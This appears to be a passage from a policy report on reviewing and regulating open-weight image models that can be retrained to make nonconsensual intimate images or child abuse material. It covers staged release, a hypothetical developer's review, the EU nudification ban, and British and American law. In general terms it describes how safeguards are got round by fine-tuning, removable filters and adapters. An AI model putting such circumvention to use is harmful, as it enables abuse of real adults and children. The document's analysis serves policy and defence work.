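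Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to share part of a model. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers while the rest run on the user's computer. With an image model, the two would have to exchange data at every step of generation, and attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption could hide the weights, but it is not yet practical for a model like FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters, because current methods can handle only tens of millions.

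### What GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 suggest about staged release

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it initially withheld the larger versions. It released the largest version 264 days after the announcement. Before then, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

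A software company spends the month writing a fix, but nobody could write one for fake text during GPT-2's delay. Staged release is most useful when someone has specific work to do before the next stage. With an image model, detector developers could train their tools on its pictures, hosting sites could prepare to screen adapters, and the model's developer could study attempted abuse.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time:

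P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders get their protection working, *λ* is the rate at which capable abusers find a substitute, and *T* is the length of the private stage in years. If defenders need three months on average and abusers need a year, *μ* is 4 and *λ* is 1. A two-month stage then succeeds 45% of the time and a six-month stage 73%. These figures are invented to illustrate why a delay can be useless if defenders are slow.

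OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 as a hosted service in April 2022 and never published the weights. It filtered sexual content from the training data, brought in independent testers, blocked celebrities' names, and checked prompts and pictures. This was much better protection than GPT-2's delay, because OpenAI could update the safeguards while people used the model. But OpenAI could not stop people from turning to Stable Diffusion four months later.

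A hosted stage can also be too short for the developer to learn much. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched a hosted version of its large language model Kimi K3 and published the weights eleven days later. Eleven days may be enough to find an obvious fault, but it leaves little time to retrain the model or build new defences.

Letting customers fine-tune the hosted model would reveal more, but it raises a problem that is worse for images than for text. Casper and colleagues say developers who allow this will usually not want to restrict the training data, because they want to see realistic misuse. With an image model, a developer who left the data unrestricted would be helping people abuse real adults and children. The developer would have to block and count such attempts instead, which would give abusers a reason to disguise them.

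No verdict is best for every model. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Permanent control by the developer | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. But permanent control did best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least casual misuse, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most. A reviewer would therefore need a good estimate of casual misuse before recommending that a developer hold back its weights.

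### One model, two reviews

Suppose a company called Larch wants to publish an open-weight image editor that keeps a person's face more recognisable than any other open-weight editor does. Training takes six weeks and costs $2 million. Larch has filtered its training pictures only loosely. In ordinary tests, the finished model produces a nude picture in 1% of attempts to undress a consenting adult in a photo. After retraining on 50 pictures, it does so in 60% of attempts.

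First, suppose a board like NSABB receives the finished model. Its members can test exactly what Larch plans to publish. They would need retraining results for Larch's model and its rivals, a description of the training data and a list of everyone who already has the weights. They would probably notice that the rivals are just as easy to retrain but produce much poorer likenesses, so Larch's model adds a serious risk. A sensible board would recommend stricter filtering, or a hosted service until Larch has trained a safer version.

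Larch could ignore this advice. Following it would cost up to $2 million more and add up to six weeks of training, so the company would be tempted to try unlearning instead and release the model on schedule. The board could embarrass Larch by publishing its opinion but could not stop the release. The board would also miss adapters that other people make later and any problem in the training data that Larch did not disclose.

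Suppose Larch faces a review like the ITPRB's before training starts. Under the U.S. Government policy, a scientist first declares whether a project might be dangerous. This step saves a lot of work in biology because most projects are harmless, but almost any capable image editor could produce NCII, so every honest developer would have to answer yes. The reviewers would need a narrower trigger, such as a new editing ability or a large gain in realism.

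Larch would then prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, with help from an expert committee. The biology policy encourages institutions to include members of the local community. The equivalent here might be people who have experienced image abuse. The policy also lets police and intelligence agencies share information with the board. For Larch's model, police and child-protection hotlines could describe what offenders currently use.

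The board would need to know where the pictures come from, how strict the filter is, what Larch expects the model to do and how Larch plans to release it. Tightening the filter at this point might cost $20,000, or 1% of the training budget. The board could also recommend a three-month hosted stage, advance notice to hosting sites and a limit on how easily users can restore nudity.

However, the board could not test a model that does not exist yet. Larch might not expect such good likenesses, and the reviewers could approve a plan that looked ordinary. As in biology, Larch could have a duty to stop if the work unexpectedly became dangerous. This would mean testing the model during training and pausing if it passed an agreed limit.

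The policy's standard for a plan would also need changing. A biology plan has to ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. Applied literally to open-weight image models, this standard would forbid every release, because no plan can ensure that users will never retrain a model to make abusive pictures. A workable standard would set a minimum effort that such retraining must take.

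The two reviews compare as follows:

| | Board like NSABB, after training | Review like the ITPRB's, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to know | how the finished model performs before and after retraining | the data, the filter, the expected abilities and the release plan |
| Can order | nothing | nothing itself, but a funder can enforce its advice |
| Cost of a stricter filter | up to $2 million | about $20,000 |
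| Would miss | undisclosed problems in the data, later adapters | unexpected abilities, projects nobody declares, later adapters |

Early review is better for Larch, provided someone tests the finished model against the agreed limit. A short final test could catch the unexpectedly good likenesses, and Larch would have known from the start what result would stop the release. However, if Larch built its editor on another company's base model, the early review would come too late to change most of the training data. The early board's advice would also be no more binding than NSABB's, because private investors pay for Larch's work.

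## Who could require a review, and what the law now demands

A private developer such as Larch has to follow a review board's advice only if a law, a funder or a business partner requires it to. The European Union has come closest to such a law. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned image generators that foreseeably produce NCII or CSAM and lack adequate safeguards, but it lets developers judge their own models before release. British and American laws mostly punish people who share abusive pictures or build tools for making them.

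### The European ban

The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The member states' governments introduced it in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had not proposed the ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the European Parliament approved the amending law in June by 423 votes to 57.

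Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two new points of Article 5(1):

- Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
- Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it, unless a defence applies under national law.

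Companies may not put such systems on the EU market or into service, and nobody may use one to make the prohibited material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for making this material. The provider of a general tool breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require "significant technical modification", and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

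According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of abusive output. Its examples are data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and ways for people to report misuse. Only the first two change the weights, so the others do little to stop an abuser who runs the model on their own computer.

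Much therefore depends on the phrase "significant technical modification", which the introduction uses without defining. Switching off an attached filter can hardly be significant, so a developer who relied on one would probably fail the test. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures is probably significant. Loading someone else's adapter is harder to classify, because it takes a minute but changes what the model can do. If regulators treat that as a minor step, developers will have to consider every adapter they could reasonably expect, and few open-weight models would pass. If regulators treat it as significant, a developer could comply by testing the published weights with the filters off, and the law would not cover the easiest route to abuse.

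The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €70 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €140,000. The lower limit protects small developers from ruin, but it also applies to a small team whose model is downloaded by millions of people.

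### Why this is not an outside review

A developer does not need anyone's approval before releasing an image model in the EU. It decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and the authorities can punish it later if they disagree. National regulators and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

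The ban still gives developers a strong reason to test. A company can hardly show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work without test results, and an outside tester's results would be more convincing than its own. Under the regulation, the CSAM ban should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence. Testers' legal protection therefore depends on the country, and a developer may have to show that its safeguards prevent CSAM without being allowed to test them directly.

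EU legislators could turn this condition into a review by adding capable image models to the high-risk products that outside assessors, called notified bodies, already check under the AI Act. But the EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The reasons given in the regulation that postponed them are late technical standards and delays in setting up the assessment system. Image models would need their own standard, including an agreed fine-tuning test, before an assessor could pass or fail them.

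The Commission also has separate powers over general-purpose AI models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations, so large image models can qualify. The Commission can examine these models before release, but it is not required to examine each one.

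Open-source developers are exempt from some of the duties on general-purpose models. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, public weights and no charge for the model, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. FLUX.2 [dev] would probably not qualify, because its licence forbids commercial use. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties mainly if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than a hobbyist would use to train an adapter.

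### Whether published weights are an "AI system"

The ban applies to AI systems, but a file of weights is a model. The original AI Act of 2024 says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. On that reading, a developer who uploads only weights has not put a prohibited system on the market, even if the model can easily make abusive pictures.

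Few developers upload only weights, though. Most also publish the code that runs the model, and a court could reasonably call the two together a system, since a user who downloads both can make pictures. The wording of the 2024 act gives a developer who publishes only weights a serious argument that the ban does not apply, although it would be odd if a developer could escape the ban by leaving out a short program that anyone can find elsewhere.

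Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the act, unless they fall under Article 5, which contains the new ban. It does not define when weights become a system. Someone who adapts a general model and offers a finished tool for undressing people can fall under the ban, but Henrik Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights group, considers it unclear in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026) whether distributing the weights does.

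Another difficulty is that the act's definition of putting a product on the market requires a commercial activity, although the product itself may be free. A company that publishes weights to attract customers probably meets this condition. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter may not. Applied to some typical cases, the rules give these results:

| What someone offers in the EU | Likely result under the ban |
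|---|---|
| A website for undressing people in photographs without consent | prohibited, because abuse is its purpose |
| A general image app that undresses people on request and has no safeguards | prohibited, because abuse is foreseeable |
| A company's weights and running code, with only a removable filter | probably prohibited, if the package is a system |
| The same weights without the code | unclear |
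| A hobbyist's free adapter for undressing people | unclear, though using it for that purpose may be illegal |

The regulation does account for open releases in one respect. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the text gives "open-source releases" as an example. A developer that cannot recall its weights therefore does not have to, but it may have to publish a safer version or ask hosting sites to remove abusive copies.

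Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), who study deepfakes at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, wanted this gap closed before the ban took effect and recommended in *Targeted and Ignored* that the rules cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version could give developers a practical answer on weights and adapters. That answer would not be definitive, because the Commission's guidelines on the older prohibitions are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*).

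### British offences for abuse tools

Britain has taken a narrower approach. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make or supply an image generator designed or adapted to produce CSAM. Similar offences cover tools for making fake intimate images of adults. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offences.

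These offences depend on what the tool is for. Someone who trains an adapter on abuse images can go to prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that the adapter is a complete AI system. But a company that publishes a general image model does not commit an offence merely by knowing that some people will misuse it. Baroness Kidron's amendment 209 was meant to fill this gap.

Britain also punishes the person who makes the picture. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for Northern Ireland's legislators, explains that a 2025 law made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image without consent. Only the lower courts can try these cases. South Korea's penalties are much harsher, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. Such laws may deter people who expect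 to be caught, but they give developers no reason to test their models.

### American law

The main federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. An adapter that reproduces an actor's face is not an intimate image, so the actor cannot use the act to make a hosting site delete it.

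Some states go further and regulate tools. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to produce, distribute or knowingly possess technology specifically designed to make AI-generated CSAM. A general image model has other purposes, so neither law is likely to apply to its developer.

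Minnesota's nudification legislation focuses on people who own or control a website, app or program that lets users digitally undress someone in a photograph. This approach suits hosted services much better than published weights, because the owner of a hosted service can block such requests.

Congress is considering stronger rules for frontier AI, the most capable systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licensing requirement under which an advanced model would need approval before release.

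None of the three is law. They would probably miss most of the image models that people abuse, because those models are much smaller than frontier language models. A large general-purpose system that also makes images might be covered, but the regulator would examine it for dangers such as cyberattacks. Congress could give the same regulator a second, narrower task for image models.

### Free speech and licensing

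Any such requirement would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterward. The outcome would depend mainly on whether publishing weights is speech and, if it is, whether a required review could satisfy the courts.

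Opponents of licensing can cite cases about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, a panel of another appeals court had ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it isn't a binding precedent. Opponents can also argue that an image model is a tool for expression, like a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though paper and ink express nothing themselves.

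Supporters of regulation reply that weights differ from source code, because a programmer can learn from reading source code but nobody can read 32 billion numbers and understand an idea their author meant to express. Even if weights are partly speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule against publishing a model that easily undresses real people in images could rest on the same reasoning.

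The supporters' argument is stronger for a rule about nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) than for one about nudity. In its 2002 ruling on synthetic images, the Supreme Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. A requirement to remove all adult nudity from training data would conflict with that principle, since most pictures of nude adults are lawful. A rule that limited how easily a model could digitally undress a person in a photo would be easier to defend, although a developer might still have to filter out nudity to comply.

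The courts allow some kinds of advance review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required that the censor prove a film is unprotected, that any delay be brief, and that a court decide quickly. If weights count as speech, a 90-day review with no fast appeal would probably fail these conditions. A two-week test with a published standard and a quick hearing would have a better chance. A duty to test and keep the results, with penalties for careless releases, would be legally safer still because nobody would need permission to publish.

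The EU openly makes the same trade-off, accepting in its regulation that the ban interferes with free expression but calling the interference justified and closely tailored. For pictures of adults, the ban covers only realistic ones of identifiable people. It does not cover cartoons, nude pictures of invented adults or anything the person shown has agreed to. In principle, these limits address much of the worry about art and satire, but a developer may still remove nudity altogether to be safe.

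### Developers abroad and anonymous uploaders

The European ban was far from fully enforced in its first days. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the top ten were still online, and the only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million from the EU.

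One day is too short to judge a ban, and regulators may close some of these sites within months. But even perfect blocking in the EU would leave most of the sites' audience, because only about a sixth of the visits came from there. Some countries are also badly prepared. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026), and Ireland's AI office was five months old.

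Published weights are harder to police than nudification sites. A site needs a stable address and a way to collect money, but an anonymous uploader needs neither. If a regulator removes a file, someone else can upload a copy under another name. A foreign company with European customers, such as Alibaba, is easier to regulate because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a system in the EU and the company could lose sales there. A small laboratory with no business in Europe could ignore a fine.

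Black Forest Labs cannot avoid the ban because it is a German company, but an anonymous group that strips the safeguards from its models probably can. Few anonymous groups can afford to train a capable base model, however, so the law can still influence the models they modify.

Regulators can also put pressure on intermediaries. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. Shultz and colleagues would add legal duties for payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, because the EU's strictest rules apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight appeared in manipulated pictures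 that were still online. Another 22 were named on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool next to their biography or portrait. Search engines could stop listing those pages.

Payment companies have shown their power over Civitai. They have less influence over someone who shares files without charge, and even commercial sites can attract users without payment companies. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a tool that gives anyone with an email address the first few pictures for free. But a site that can never charge for the rest will struggle to pay for its computers, so cutting off payments may work slowly.

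Governments can use public money to gain some influence over developers, as they do in biology. A government could require an outside misuse test before it pays to train an open-weight image model, provides time on a public supercomputer or buys a company's services. This would be quicker than passing a licensing law, and easier to defend in an American court because the developer could decline the money. It would apply to universities and companies with government customers, but not to a start-up like Larch that relies on private investment.

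Larch would still need somewhere to put its files. Without any new law, a large hosting site could refuse to list a capable new base model that lacked a report from an independent tester. The developer might use a smaller site instead, but it would lose much of the audience that makes publishing worthwhile.
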